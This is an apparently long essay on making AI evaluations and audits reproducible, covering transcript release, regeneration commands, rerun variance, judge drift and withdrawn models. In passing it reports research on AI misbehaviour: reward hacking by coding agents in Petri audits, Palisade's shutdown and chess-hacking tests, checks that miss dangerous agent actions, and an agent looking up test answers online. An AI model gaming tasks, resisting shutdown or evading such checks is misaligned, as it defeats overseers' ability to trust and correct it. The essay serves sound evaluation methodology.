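### Releasing part of the record

Publishing transcripts can spoil a test because they contain the questions and often the answers. Developers may then collect these as training data, and an agent with internet access could look them up during a later test, as happened with Cybench. If the shopping auditor publishes all 50 scenarios, the next audit may need new ones.

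Other transcripts contain personal details or dangerous instructions, and contracts with developers may forbid publication. Dubois and colleagues advise removing personal information when preparing transcripts for analysis. An auditor who does this should also publish a hash of the edited file. Dangerous material is harder to edit because removing it may also remove the evidence for the label. The UK institute used a private set of tasks and withheld the models' names, so outsiders cannot confirm which model refused 30% of the time.

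There are several compromises between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

| Release | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows only | Arithmetic, missing runs, other ways of averaging | Whether a label fits its conversation | Very little |
| Rows and a random sample of transcripts | The judge's approximate error rates | Rare events outside the sample | Some test questions become public |
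| Rows for everyone, transcripts for approved readers | Everything, but only for those readers | The public has to trust the readers' account | Vetting and supervising access |
| Everything | Labels, errors and rare events | Runs the auditor left out | The test may be unusable afterwards |

Audit rows are more useful if they store the steps behind a label, because readers can't test other scoring rules from the label alone. The open debate records of *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* include the stored answers, so readers can rescore them. The original scoring takes the last valid letter in a reply when the program finds no clear answer. Dropping that rule changed the classification of 55 of the 957 debates that could still be classified, or almost 6%.

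CAISI recommends a representative sample for auditors who need to keep some questions secret. For the sample to be convincing, somebody other than the auditor should choose it. The shopping auditor could publish hashes of all 1,000 transcripts and then use a public random number to select 100, much as Panossian did for the assignment in his experiment. But only about 13 of the 100 would be flagged, and perhaps nine or ten would be truly misleading, too few to estimate well how many such cases the judge catches. Selecting 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts at random would work better, as long as the auditor states the rule so that readers can weight the two groups.

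Approved readers can examine material that is unsafe to publish, but the public then depends on what those readers are allowed to see and report. OpenAI redacted parts of the report on the Hugging Face investigation before publication. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public cannot verify this, but a statement from named investigators is better evidence than an assurance from OpenAI alone.

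## Rebuilding the reported numbers with one command

A reader who has the transcripts and rows of the shopping audit could try to rebuild the 13% from the auditor's written description of the method. These descriptions usually leave out small steps, such as how to handle an empty reply, so the reader would have to guess. If the reader got 12%, nobody would know whether the auditor had made a mistake or the reader had guessed wrong.

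A regeneration command is a program, published with the audit, that rebuilds the finished tables from the stored files when the reader types one line. It makes no new calls to a model, so the reader doesn't need an account with the provider and can still run it after the developer has retired the model.

### What the command does

For the shopping audit, the program could work like this:

```
regenerate:
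    for each file in the manifest:
        stop if its SHA-256 hash differs from the published one
    install the exact software versions on the list

    for each stored transcript:
        label = read the label from the judge's stored reply
        write an audit row (model, scenario, repeat, label, transcript hash)
    stop if there are not exactly 1,000 rows, or if any label is missing

    flagged  = number of rows labelled "misleading"     # 130
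    rate     = flagged / 1000                           # 13%
    interval = rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / 1000)  # 11% to 15%
    write the tables and figures

    for each number in the published report:
        stop if it differs from the rebuilt number
    print "all numbers match"
```

The judge is also a language model, so the auditor has to store its replies along with the conversations. The command only reads the labels from those replies. Running the judge again would re-score the conversations, and some labels might change.

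The hashes can reveal edited or damaged files if the reader compares the right ones. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured how often server descriptions changed over 89 days in a public registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to find and use outside tools. The released data replaces the servers' names with codes. One hash in the results file belongs to the original data with the names, so it won't match the released version, and the correct hash is in a separate list.

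Fixed software versions matter because a newer version of a statistics package may calculate something differently. Bharti reduced this risk by writing the two analysis scripts using only Python's standard library. Steps that use random numbers also need a fixed seed, the starting value that makes a random sequence repeatable. In the registry study, the seed determined whether one interval reached a particular measurement, because the end of the interval was only about 0.01 percentage points from that measurement.

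The strictest check is to compare the rebuilt files with the published ones byte for byte. Plain text and tables can pass this test easily. Chart files often contain hidden details such as the time of creation, so two charts that look identical can fail it. Bharti now strips these details from the published figure. An auditor can also have the program write the numbers directly into the report instead of copying them by hand.

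The program has to stop when something is wrong. Suppose four harmless transcripts were missing from the shopping audit. A program that skipped them would calculate 130 / 996, which still rounds to the reported 13%, so the reader wouldn't notice the gap unless the program also checked the number of rows.

### How far back the command goes

Auditors use the phrase "one command" for programs that start from very different files.

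| Starting point | What the reader rebuilds | What this could expose in the shopping audit |
|---|---|---|
| Summary files | Charts and formatted tables | A bar drawn at 16% for a model whose rate is 8% |
| Audit rows | Rates and intervals | A missing row or a wrong average |
| Stored transcripts and judge replies | Labels, and everything calculated from them | A program that misread the judge's replies |
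| The models | New transcripts | A result that came from one unusual run |

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tested whether open models take actions that they have called wrong in a separate conversation, states which parts of its work a reader can reproduce. Anyone can redraw its figures in seconds from the public repository. Recomputing the statistics takes minutes on an ordinary computer, but the scripts read about 133 GB of data that the repository does not include. A smaller public table, with one line for each run, is enough to recompute most of the statistics. Regenerating the models' outputs requires graphics processors and new model calls. Where answers are sampled randomly, a reader should expect a similar distribution of answers but not the same text.

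Starting from transcripts rather than rows can make a very large difference. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested whether five models still solve a word problem when its numbers appear in another form, such as a fraction or scientific notation. On the 1,000 problems with scientific notation, one small Qwen model scored 34.7% under the original scoring program, which could not parse answers like "1.494 x 10^4" even though the prompt had not ruled them out. When a revised program accepted that notation and some minor formatting variations, the same stored responses scored 98.5%. Another model's score rose from 1.7% to 98.8%.

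A reader who had only the original labels would have recomputed 34.7% exactly and had no reason to doubt it. Atta-Duncan reports both scores and supplies the command "make paper" to rebuild the paper. But the raw responses from the five main runs were too large for the public archive, so readers must request them to redo the scoring. Without them, the command reruns only the later steps for those runs.

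Few commands rebuild everything, so it helps if the auditor lists the exceptions. Bharti names four:

- **Removed names.** Some figures describe how changes are spread among publishers, and the released data no longer identifies them.
- **A different source.** One estimate uses publication dates from the registry itself, which are not in the released data.
- **Private data.** Counts from Bharti's own commercial scanner come from records that remain unpublished.
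- **Ties.** Replacing names with codes changed the order of servers that had tied in a ranking.

Replacing the servers' names with codes for privacy changed some of the results. The study ranked servers by how often their descriptions had changed before, then measured how many later changes an auditor would catch by re-checking only the top-ranked servers. Only about 5% of servers had changed at all, so the rest were tied and the program ordered them by name. For an auditor who re-checked the top 30%, the share of changes caught fell from 50.8% with the real names to 39.2% with the codes. For the top 5%, which the main result uses, it moved only from 19.3% to 19.5%. A reader who had not seen the list of exceptions might have mistaken the drop of nearly 12 points for an error in the paper.

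These releases vary widely in size. Bharti fitted 120 observations of a registry that grew to about 19,000 servers into 1.3 MB by storing only what had changed each time. For most audits, the auditor's time is probably a bigger burden than file size, because every manual step has to become code. Writing that code from the start takes much less work than reconstructing six months of spreadsheet edits before publication.

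### The persona-panel study

A conclusion can be unsupported even when a replay reproduces every reported number. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play games of strategy as sixteen invented personas. Each persona was a sentence with a name, an age, an occupation and traits such as "patient" or "competitive". Some researchers hope to replace human participants with simulated ones like these, and often judge the simulations by whether their average behaviour resembles human averages.

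The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation makes more sense when the game is likely to continue, because the other player can return the favour or retaliate. Nakajima therefore compared games with a 10% and a 90% chance of another round, using two wordings of the instructions.

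Before collecting the data, Nakajima registered a broad range for the average cooperation rate in the opening round, from 36% to 63%. Three of the four combinations of wording and chance fell within that range, and the fourth was about one point below it, at 34.9%.

The public command replays 4,916 runs without a single call to a model. Of these, 4,896 originally used a language model, and their replay matches the record byte for byte. The other 20 used fixed strategies, and the program recomputes them from their stored random seeds and game files. Nakajima describes the procedure in most detail for the earliest of the three phases that the command covers:

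1. The program builds every prompt again from its template.
2. It uses the prompt's hash to find the stored response.
3. It parses the raw response again and recomputes the move and the payoff.
4. It checks that the numbers of random draws and model calls match the record.

This is more thorough than the shopping example above, which doesn't check that the stored prompts are the ones the auditor meant to send. The records also include 24 requests from the later phases that ended without a complete response because of faults at the provider. The analysis excludes the runs those requests belonged to.

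Every run passed the replay, but one of the study's main conclusions did not hold up in review. Under one registered rule, a persona passed if it clearly cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue, and persona 13 passed. With one of the two wordings, it cooperated in 4 of 12 opening moves when the chance of another round was 10%, and in 9 of 12 when it was 90%. Nakajima had predicted that no persona would pass. A discussion sealed before the data existed described such a pass as the headline result, because it would show that at least one persona responded to incentives.

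Outside reviewers found two faults in the rule. Sixteen personas and two wordings gave 32 chances for a pass, and the rule did not adjust for this. It also counted the two opening moves in each game as independent, so the six games in each condition were treated as 12 independent observations.

Nakajima reanalysed the stored data in three ways. Each analysis shuffled the results between conditions 200,000 times to see how often chance would produce a difference as large as the largest one observed. Only personas whose cooperation rate was clearly away from both 0% and 100% were eligible, and the analyses used different criteria for this.

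| How the analysis judged eligibility | Largest eligible difference | How often chance matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, counting each move separately | Persona 13, 41.7 points | 5.9% |
| Resampling whole games | Persona 13, 41.7 points | 4.3% |
| Conservative intervals based on whole games | Persona 5, 8.3 points | 77.3% |

Under the conservative method, persona 13 narrowly failed to qualify. One of its intervals began at 4.7%, below the 5% limit, and the other ended at 95.4%, above the 95% limit.

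Nobody had registered any of the three analyses in advance, so Nakajima does not use the 4.3% to support the claim, even though it falls below the usual 5% threshold. The 77.3% does not refute the claim either, because with only six games in each condition, the conservative method could not have produced a figure below about 7.5% and so could never have confirmed an effect. Nakajima concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out the result for persona 13, and plans a new test with enough games to decide.

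Other registered tests were also fragile. One passed if fewer than 10% of 32 combinations of persona and condition showed mixed behaviour, meaning neither almost always cooperating nor almost always defecting. Under the original rule, three combinations were mixed (9.4%), so the test passed. Two were mixed under the conservative method, but five (15.6%) were mixed under a third reasonable method, and the test would have failed. In another test, personas appeared to outweigh the wording of the task, but that result depended entirely on one condition, in which the persona models could have been choosing by either an option's label or its payoff.

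A more basic weakness, which gave the paper its title, was that comparing the personas with human averages was a poor test of whether they could stand in for people in an experiment. Across all the personas, raising the chance of another round from 10% to 90% increased cooperation by about 8 points, but the 95% interval ran from roughly −17 to +33. The personas could meet the human benchmark even though it was unclear whether they responded to incentives at all. No replay could have shown this, because the program had calculated the averages correctly.

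Nakajima left the original verdicts and the sealed discussion unchanged and added the new interpretation beside them. Readers can see that persona 13 passed the rule as registered and why that pass no longer supports the headline. If Nakajima had replaced the old analysis, the command would still have worked, but readers would not have known about the change.

The outside reviewers were AI systems. That matters little for the two faults they found in the rule, because anyone can confirm those from the published files, but their review gives less assurance that no other faults remain. One reviewer also specified the new analyses and managed how they were added to the paper, so it was no longer an independent check on those analyses. Another later compared the revised paper with the generated results and the repository's history, using an anonymous copy.

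### Tracing a number back to a model call

A replay begins with the stored responses, so it cannot show that a model produced them. Nakajima acknowledges this. OpenAI did not sign the responses, and nobody hashed each one as it arrived. The published hashes would reveal only changes made after the database was sealed.

Palisade, the non-profit behind the shutdown tests, tries to close this gap by having another company record its model calls. Palisade's research lead, Volkov, explains the method in the talk *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, using a study of chess hacking by AI agents as an example. If a chart shows 13%, the team can trace that value to the judge's labels or the human scores behind it, and then to the original calls in the outside company's log. Volkov says researchers cannot alter those records afterwards.

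The team also keeps all the experiment's data in the same repository as its code, and the paper includes only what is in that repository. A server builds the charts and the paper from the repository, so no result can depend on a correction that exists only on one person's laptop. When a chart changes, colleagues can compare it with the earlier version and see which change in the data or code caused the difference.

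Volkov reports that a critic attacked a Palisade study in a widely shared Twitter thread, then withdrew the criticism after seeing the data. This is Palisade's own account, but it shows how access to a study's data can settle a dispute that would otherwise depend on reputation.

An outside log makes it much harder to invent or edit a response. A researcher could still leave out unwelcome runs unless someone compares the full log with the reported panel. The log also helps outsiders only if they can see it. For the shopping audit, the logging company could publish the number of calls and a hash of the complete log, and open the log to approved readers.

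Even genuine, complete records can come from a faulty run. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports sixteen studies of which stored memories a model chooses to verify when it can check only one or two. In one study, a setting meant to disable web search switched it on instead, and text from the web entered the prompts. A replay would have reproduced the contaminated results. Unexpected costs were the first sign of the fault, and the models' written explanations then confirmed it.

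Nakayashiki now checks before every run that each condition has the expected number of prompt tokens (the units of text a model reads), a check that would have blocked the faulty run. An auditor could build the same check into a regeneration command, since many providers report the token count with each response. In the shopping audit, a prompt that should contain 310 tokens but was recorded at 2,900 would be worth inspecting.

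### What the command catches and what it misses

A working command shows that the published files produce the published numbers. The table separates the faults in the shopping audit that running the command exposes from those it reproduces.

| Fault | Does the command expose it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone typed 13% where the data give 12% | Yes | |
| Some transcripts are missing | Yes, if it counts the rows | |
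| Someone corrected a label by hand and kept no record | Yes, if it rebuilds labels from the judge's replies | |
| The judge mistook a clear warning for deception | No | Reading the transcripts |
| The auditor invented some of the transcripts | No | A log kept by somebody else |
| The auditor tried three judging rules and reported one | No | A preregistration with an honest pilot history |
| The code uses an unsuitable formula | No | A second analysis |

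Reblitz-Richardson found several kinds of mistakes after publishing a first version of the paper. Part of one table came from a calculation that was never in the repository, and when a script in the repository recalculated it, some values changed in the third decimal place. The paper also compared a prediction for 88 scenarios with an observed result for 100. The observed figure for the same 88 was 0.125, not 0.100. An example scenario in the paper didn't match the one in the data files. A command that rebuilt every table and quotation would probably have caught these three mistakes before publication, but it would have caught the mismatched comparison only if the code required both figures to cover the same scenarios.

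Rebuilding the numbers with one command would not have caught a fault in how the study generated its random answers. The program reused the same sequence of random numbers for every scenario, so answers that should have been independent were partly linked. The original code would have produced the same overly narrow intervals every time. Allowing for the link widened the affected intervals by 10% to 48%. On one main measure, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the model the study examined most closely, acted against its own judgement 10 percentage points more often under pressure than without it. The lower end of the interval for that difference moved from 2 points to zero. A second measure, which did not depend on the random answers, still showed an effect.

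Code can also run correctly but calculate the wrong quantity. Bharti first estimated that someone monitoring the registry would have to re-check about 20 changed descriptions a day. That estimate followed a fixed group of servers, so it left out servers that joined later and counted repeated changes only once. A direct count gave almost 39 a day. Bharti found this error and four others by checking the paper's claims against the released data. Rerunning the scripts would only have reproduced the numbers behind the first estimate.

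### A second, independently written analysis

Rerunning the same program repeats any mistakes in it. A second analysis works best if another person writes it from the preregistered plan and the stored transcripts, without seeing the original code.

Suppose the shopping auditor's program labels a conversation misleading whenever the judge's reply contains the word "misleading", and in 40 cases the judge wrote "not misleading". The program would count those 40 anyway and report 130 misleading conversations every time it ran. A second analyst who read only the judge's final verdict would get 90, or 9%. Comparing the two sets of rows would show which 40 conversations were labeled differently.

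They should compare the rows even when the totals agree. If each program wrongly flagged ten harmless conversations that the other did not, both might report 130 while disagreeing about 20 conversations.

In the registry study, Bharti initially tried to measure how long servers stay unchanged from their publication dates, without realising that the registry resets the date with each new version. The result looked plausible and was internally consistent, and Bharti noticed the mistake only because a figure derived in another way contradicted it.

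But a disagreement does not show which analysis is wrong. In the same study, a new program compared descriptions in the registry with hashes that Bharti's scanner had stored earlier, and flagged 781 descriptions as out of date. Of these, 34 had not changed, and were flagged only because the scanner had removed spaces at the beginning and end before calculating the hash and the new program didn't. The two analysts of the shopping audit should therefore settle each difference by checking the original files, and publish what they found.

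Some disagreements come from gaps in the plan rather than from either program. One analyst might treat the 1,000 shopping transcripts as independent, while the other allows for repeated answers to the same scenario and reports a wider interval. If the plan specified only "with a 95% interval", both analysts followed it. In one of Nakayashiki's studies, the written registration did not specify how to pair results when some runs were lost, so the rule came from the analysis program, which was already fixed. A second analyst working only from the text could reasonably have chosen another rule.

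Two analysts can also make the same mistake. If both start from the audit rows, neither will find an error in the step that produced them. If both use the same statistics package, any fault in it can affect both results. Having an AI system write the second program makes this check much less work, but the second program adds little independence if the same system wrote the first.

An analyst who writes or corrects a program after seeing the results has another chance to choose a convenient answer. In Nakayashiki's study of how far a one-character change in a prompt shifts which memory a model checks, a correction reversed the first report. The corrected program, written after the plan was set, gave a shift of 78.0 percentage points. Nakayashiki then registered a new run under the study's original decision rule, and it gave a shift of 81.7 points.

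## What happens when the same audit is run again

Nakayashiki's new run differed from the earlier one by 3.7 points, and small differences like this are normal in a rerun. If the shopping auditor reran all 1,000 conversations and got 15%, a reader would have to decide whether the two extra points were ordinary variation or a sign that something was wrong.

### Why identical requests get different answers

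A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the provider's software draws one at random. At temperature 1.0, the setting in the shopping audit, the software picks a token that has a 30% probability about three times in ten, so two runs soon diverge.

Some providers let customers set a seed so that the random draws repeat. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so it makes no random draws. But neither setting fixes the probabilities, which can change slightly from one call to the next.

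A model's output can change between identical requests because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it stores the result as 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it stores as 101. Running a model takes billions of additions. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the processor groups the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model chooses, and all the later text depends on that choice.

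Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to tianpan.co's *The Bug You Can't Reproduce Because the Model Picked a Different Token* (2026). The lab attributed the variation to batching.

An auditor who runs an open model on their own machines has more control. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), all 34 repeated calls matched exactly on a server the researchers controlled, but none of the four repeated calls to a hosted model matched at temperature 1.0 with a fixed seed. Four is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have silently ignored the seed.

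Temperature zero can also change what an audit measures. If shoppers use a model at temperature 1.0, an audit at zero tests a setting they don't use. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers who choose zero for reproducibility to say so and to acknowledge that the setting may affect output quality.

### How often hosted models repeat themselves

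In *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues measured how often models repeat an answer exactly. They gave eight models tasks such as summarising a scientific abstract in three sentences, always at temperature zero. Over 4,104 runs, hosted models reproduced their own answers 22.1% of the time, and models run on local computers did so 95.6% of the time.

The supplement defines the match rate as the share of abstracts for which all five answers were identical. However, it gives some single abstracts a rate of 0.644, which fits a share of matching pairs (29 of 45) much better. So the 22.1% is probably the chance that two answers match.

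The gap between 22.1% and 95.6% doesn't isolate the effect of hosting, because the models also differed. The local models were small open ones with seven to nine billion parameters, while the hosted ones included GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another hosted model, Perplexity Sonar, had the lowest match rates (1% to 10%), but it also searches the web, so its input could change between calls. For a fairer comparison, Rover and colleagues had a hosting company serve one of the small models they also ran locally. They concluded that the complexity of a provider's production system causes the variation, not remote hosting itself. This is plausible, but it depends on one small model.

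Setting a seed did not guarantee a match either. On a task of extracting facts from an abstract, GPT-4 had a match rate of 44% with a seed, while DeepSeek Chat reached 80% without one. Anthropic's service did not accept a seed.

Most of the differing answers had nearly the same meaning by an automatic measure of similarity. But an audit depends more on labels than on wording, and similarly worded answers can get different labels, because a single "not" can turn good advice about a warranty into bad advice. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) compared labels by sending the same prompts about medical devices to 14 commercial deployments several times. None returned the same output each time for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one label.

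Changes in individual labels can cancel out in the total. If 30 of the shopping conversations went from harmless to misleading in a rerun and 28 went the other way, the rate would move by only 0.2 points. But totals can also move a lot. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues ran five hosted models ten times under settings meant to remove randomness, and accuracy differed between runs by up to 15%.

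The analysis can also vary if a model does it. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to analyse the same data, with ten attempts at each of 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature. Identical settings sometimes produced substantively different estimates, and even at temperature zero some of these estimates led to different conclusions about the research question. An auditor who uses a model for the statistics should therefore have it write the code once and save that code.

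### Repeating a whole evaluation

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) examines how much such variation affects a published ranking. The models in the study read a prompt written for another AI system and listed its parts, such as rules and conditions. Sarkar compared lists from repeated runs by dividing the number of parts two lists shared by the number of distinct parts across them. Two lists of ten parts with eight in common would score 8/12, or 0.67.

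In one set of prompts, most of the parts were already marked, so the models mainly had to copy them. In a later set, the models had to find the parts themselves.

| | Marked prompts | Unmarked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 11 |
| Prompts | 22, written for testing | 19, from public software projects |
| Runs per prompt | 2 to 5 | 3 |
| Average overlap | 0.39 to 0.96, depending on the model | 0.22 over all models |
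| Gaps in the data | Models completed between 3 and 22 prompts | 557 of 627 planned outputs stored; 196 of 209 model-prompt pairs had enough runs to compare |

The two columns do not show how much the markings helped, because the prompts and most of the models also differed. The 70 missing outputs bias the unmarked results slightly towards models that finish the task, since a model that fails once on a prompt is more likely to fail again. Different names for the same part explain little of the low overlap. When Sarkar ignored differences in prefixes and punctuation, the average overlap rose only from 0.22 to 0.25, although synonyms still counted as different.

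The ranking of the eight models on the marked prompts was much less certain than it looked. Sarkar redrew the prompts at random 10,000 times and reranked the models each time. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the usable draws, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%. The top model had completed only three prompts. A repeat of this evaluation with similar prompts would probably rank the same model last, but could well rank a different one first.

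Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy. Mistral's large model was slightly more consistent across runs than its small one (0.80 against 0.77), but it found only 84% of the marked parts, compared with 94% for the small one.

### When the provider switches the model

An auditor can request one model and get an answer from another. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as deleting a database, to see whether different checks miss the same dangerous actions. Yang collected new verdicts from three language-model judges and recorded which model answered each call.

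One judge was supposed to be Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of its 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the field in each response that names the model. The switch mostly affected one of the three collections of test actions, so an analyst comparing the collections could have mistaken a change of model for a difference between the actions. It also overturned an analysis rule that Yang had declared in advance. Yang's older verdicts have no field naming the model, so nobody can tell whether a switch had happened before.

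The main finding held when the audit was repeated. Both judges missed 5.2% of the dangerous actions. Each missed 10.5% on its own, so independent errors would have overlapped on only 1.1%. A further collection with fixed versions showed the same pattern.

Yang withdrew seven other candidate conclusions during the analysis and includes them in the released files. Five conclusions also reversed depending on whether a verdict of "review", which sends the action to a person, counted as stopping it. A rerun could not have settled how to score that verdict, and Yang reports the results under both rules.

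The shopping auditor's rows should therefore record both the model requested and the model named in the response. The name in the response is reliable only if the provider is honest and careful. Sarkar points out that a customer cannot confirm which model answered, and that an unannounced update under the same name would look just like random variation.

### When the judge changes

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) define a judge as the combination of the exact model, the prompt format, the scoring rules, the settings, the program that reads the verdict and the system that serves the model. If any of these changes, they treat the result as a new judge.

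In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 2,377 student essays to measure the effect of changing the model. Eleven judges marked every essay at least three times, and the twelfth did so only for the Portuguese essays. On Portuguese essays scored out of 1,000, all five version changes tested shifted the average mark, by up to 133 points. A school that changed versions between two year groups could have seen its average fall by that much even if the students wrote equally well. All the judges ran on one platform, so the shifts may partly reflect how it served each version.

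Averaging repeated markings by the same judge made its marks more stable but no more accurate. One or two markings were enough for good consistency, yet judges still differed by up to 219 points in how harshly they marked. Usami and colleagues cite a similar finding by Norman and colleagues, whose judges gave the same verdict on a retest but were still influenced by the order of the answers.

Sunkavalli also tried to detect these shifts by marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions. This exposed four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. The shopping auditor could keep a similar set of reference transcripts and have the judge label them before each run. The set would probably need more than 20 transcripts, because a yes-or-no label carries less information than a mark out of 1,000.

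A small change to a judge's instructions can greatly change its scores. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added a three-sentence instruction to mark a computer-science exam harshly. For 14 of the 17 open models, the average error rose to eight points or more on a 35-point scale. On another exam, the same instruction made seven of the 17 more accurate, because they had been marking too generously. A rerun should therefore use the judge's original instructions word for word, even if a new wording seems clearer.

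### When an AI system conducts the audit

The shopping audit uses fixed scenarios, but in some audits another language model invents the scenario and plays the user, reacting to what the target model does. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an audit depends on the background material given to the auditor model. They used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model conducts the conversation and judge models then score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

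One study tested four pairs of auditor and target models, usually with 20 conversations per condition. One behaviour it measured was reward hacking, in which a coding agent uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. In the two pairs with Grok 4.5 as auditor, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 when the auditor received an existing software project for inspiration. In the two pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, scores were near the minimum with or without the project, so the choice of auditor made a large difference even when no project was provided.

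By contrast, giving the auditor transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour raised scores in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The auditor had also received a summary of the test that the transcripts came from. In a follow-up experiment, this summary alone produced most of the increase, which suggests that the increase was not mainly due to the auditor learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts. The effect disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently.

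Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on two other behaviours: following harmful instructions and giving in to a user who insists on a bad code change. Each condition had so few conversations that they could have missed a moderate effect. In the tests of harmful instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's provider also refused many of the auditor's requests as possible cybersecurity risks. This did not happen when the auditor had the software project, so background material can determine whether an audit takes place.

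To rerun an automated audit, an outsider needs the auditor model's version, its full instructions and every file it received. Even then, the auditor will generate new scenarios, so the two results will probably differ more than they would with a fixed list of prompts.

### How far apart two runs should be

For the shopping audit, a reader can calculate how large a difference to expect. Suppose that the true rate is 13% in both runs and that nothing has changed at the provider or in the judge. In 95% of cases, the two observed rates should differ by less than

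1.96 × √(2 × p(1 − p) / n × k),

where p is 0.13 and n is 1,000. The 2 is there because both runs vary by chance. The factor k depends on how similar the transcripts of one scenario are and on whether the second run uses the same scenarios.

| Assumption | k | 95% of differences are below |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts are independent | 1 | 2.9 points |
| Correlation of 0.3 within a scenario, same 50 scenarios | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 2.5 points |
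| Correlation of 0.3 within a scenario, 50 new scenarios | 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 | 7.6 points |

A correlation of 0.3 means that models mislead more often in some scenarios than in others. If the second run reuses the scenarios, their influence is the same both times and cancels out, so the rates should be closer than they would be if the transcripts were independent. If the second auditor writes new scenarios, models may mislead more often in those, and each scenario affects 20 transcripts (four models with five repeats).

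The calculation assumes that any two transcripts of a scenario are equally correlated, even when different models wrote them. It also assumes that the new scenarios come from the same range of situations as the old ones. The correlation of 0.3 is invented, but an auditor could estimate it from the audit rows.

Even unlimited repeats of the 50 scenarios would only reduce the 7.6 points to about 7.2. Running 250 scenarios once on each model, which also makes 1,000 conversations, would reduce the figure to about 4.1.

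Checking whether the second rate lies inside the first run's confidence interval (here 11% to 15%), as readers sometimes do, is too strict because it ignores chance variation in the second run. With independent transcripts, about one in six properly conducted reruns would fail this check.

### When a different number counts against the claim

If a rerun with the same scenarios gives 17%, the four-point difference is well above 2.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. To find out what changed, the auditor can start by having the current judge label the old transcripts again. If it labels about 17% of them misleading, the judge has become stricter and the models may be behaving as before. If it still labels 13% misleading, the auditor should compare the model names and token counts in the two sets of rows, then read the scenarios where the labels changed most.

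If an audit gives a figure of 13% and a rerun gives 17%, both may be correct if the provider updated a model in between. The new figure would still count against a claim that doesn't specify the version, such as "chat models mislead users in 13% of cases". If the models, settings and judge were all the same, the 17% is good evidence that the original figure was too low or stated too precisely.

With new scenarios, the same four-point difference would be unremarkable. A larger one is harder to judge. The second team wrote 50 new shopping scenarios and found a rate of 6%, seven points below the first audit's 13% and just inside the limit of 7.6. But if we assume that both audits share a true rate of 9.5%, halfway between the two results, the limit falls to about 6.7 and the difference is just outside it. This is weak evidence against the 13%, and testing a third set of scenarios would be more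 useful than arguing about the threshold.

Even when nothing has changed, one rerun in 20 will exceed the limit by chance. An auditor who plans several reruns should fix the number in advance and report all of them. A matching result is limited evidence for the claim, because a judge that misclassifies polite warnings as deception will do so again in the rerun.

### After a model is withdrawn

Researchers can rerun an audit only while its models are available. Sarkar finished measuring on 11 June 2026, and the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models on 15 July. By 17 August, customers could no longer use 10 of the 15 models named in the study. Claude Sonnet 4, one of Sunkavalli's judges, became unavailable after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones.

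Once a model is no longer available, an audit of it can be checked only with what the auditor stored. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs from the marked prompts, so it was possible to test the accuracy of the lists and redo much of the analysis after the models had gone. Sarkar also found that two reasonable rules for combining repeated measurements gave different results for four of the eight models. The share of model-prompt pairs with perfect agreement was 28% under one rule and 20% under the other.

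An early version of the study claimed that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible through the provider, after all 27 logged attempts with one of them had failed. Sarkar later noticed that the study's own software timed out after 60 seconds and recorded any slower reply as a connection failure, which could explain the result. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not establish the cause, because the model has since been retired and the failed attempts left no output to examine. Auditors should store failed calls as well, with their error messages and timings.

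Some researchers now plan from the start for models to be withdrawn. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) released 3.3 GB of model outputs from 37 experiments and treats them as the fixed basis for its numbers. It offers new runs only as a test of whether the same procedure gives comparable results on the models available at the time. An auditor who learns that a model is about to be retired can also run the full panel once more, so that later readers can see how much the model's results varied between runs, which a single set of transcripts cannot show.

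## What evaluators publish in practice

Sarkar could recheck results from withdrawn models because the raw outputs were still on file. Many researchers publish much less, judging by two 2026 surveys of what papers disclose about their evaluations. Neither survey involved running code or recomputing the papers' results, so both measure whether records exist, not whether they can be used to reproduce the results.

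### Fifty-five papers on pipelines

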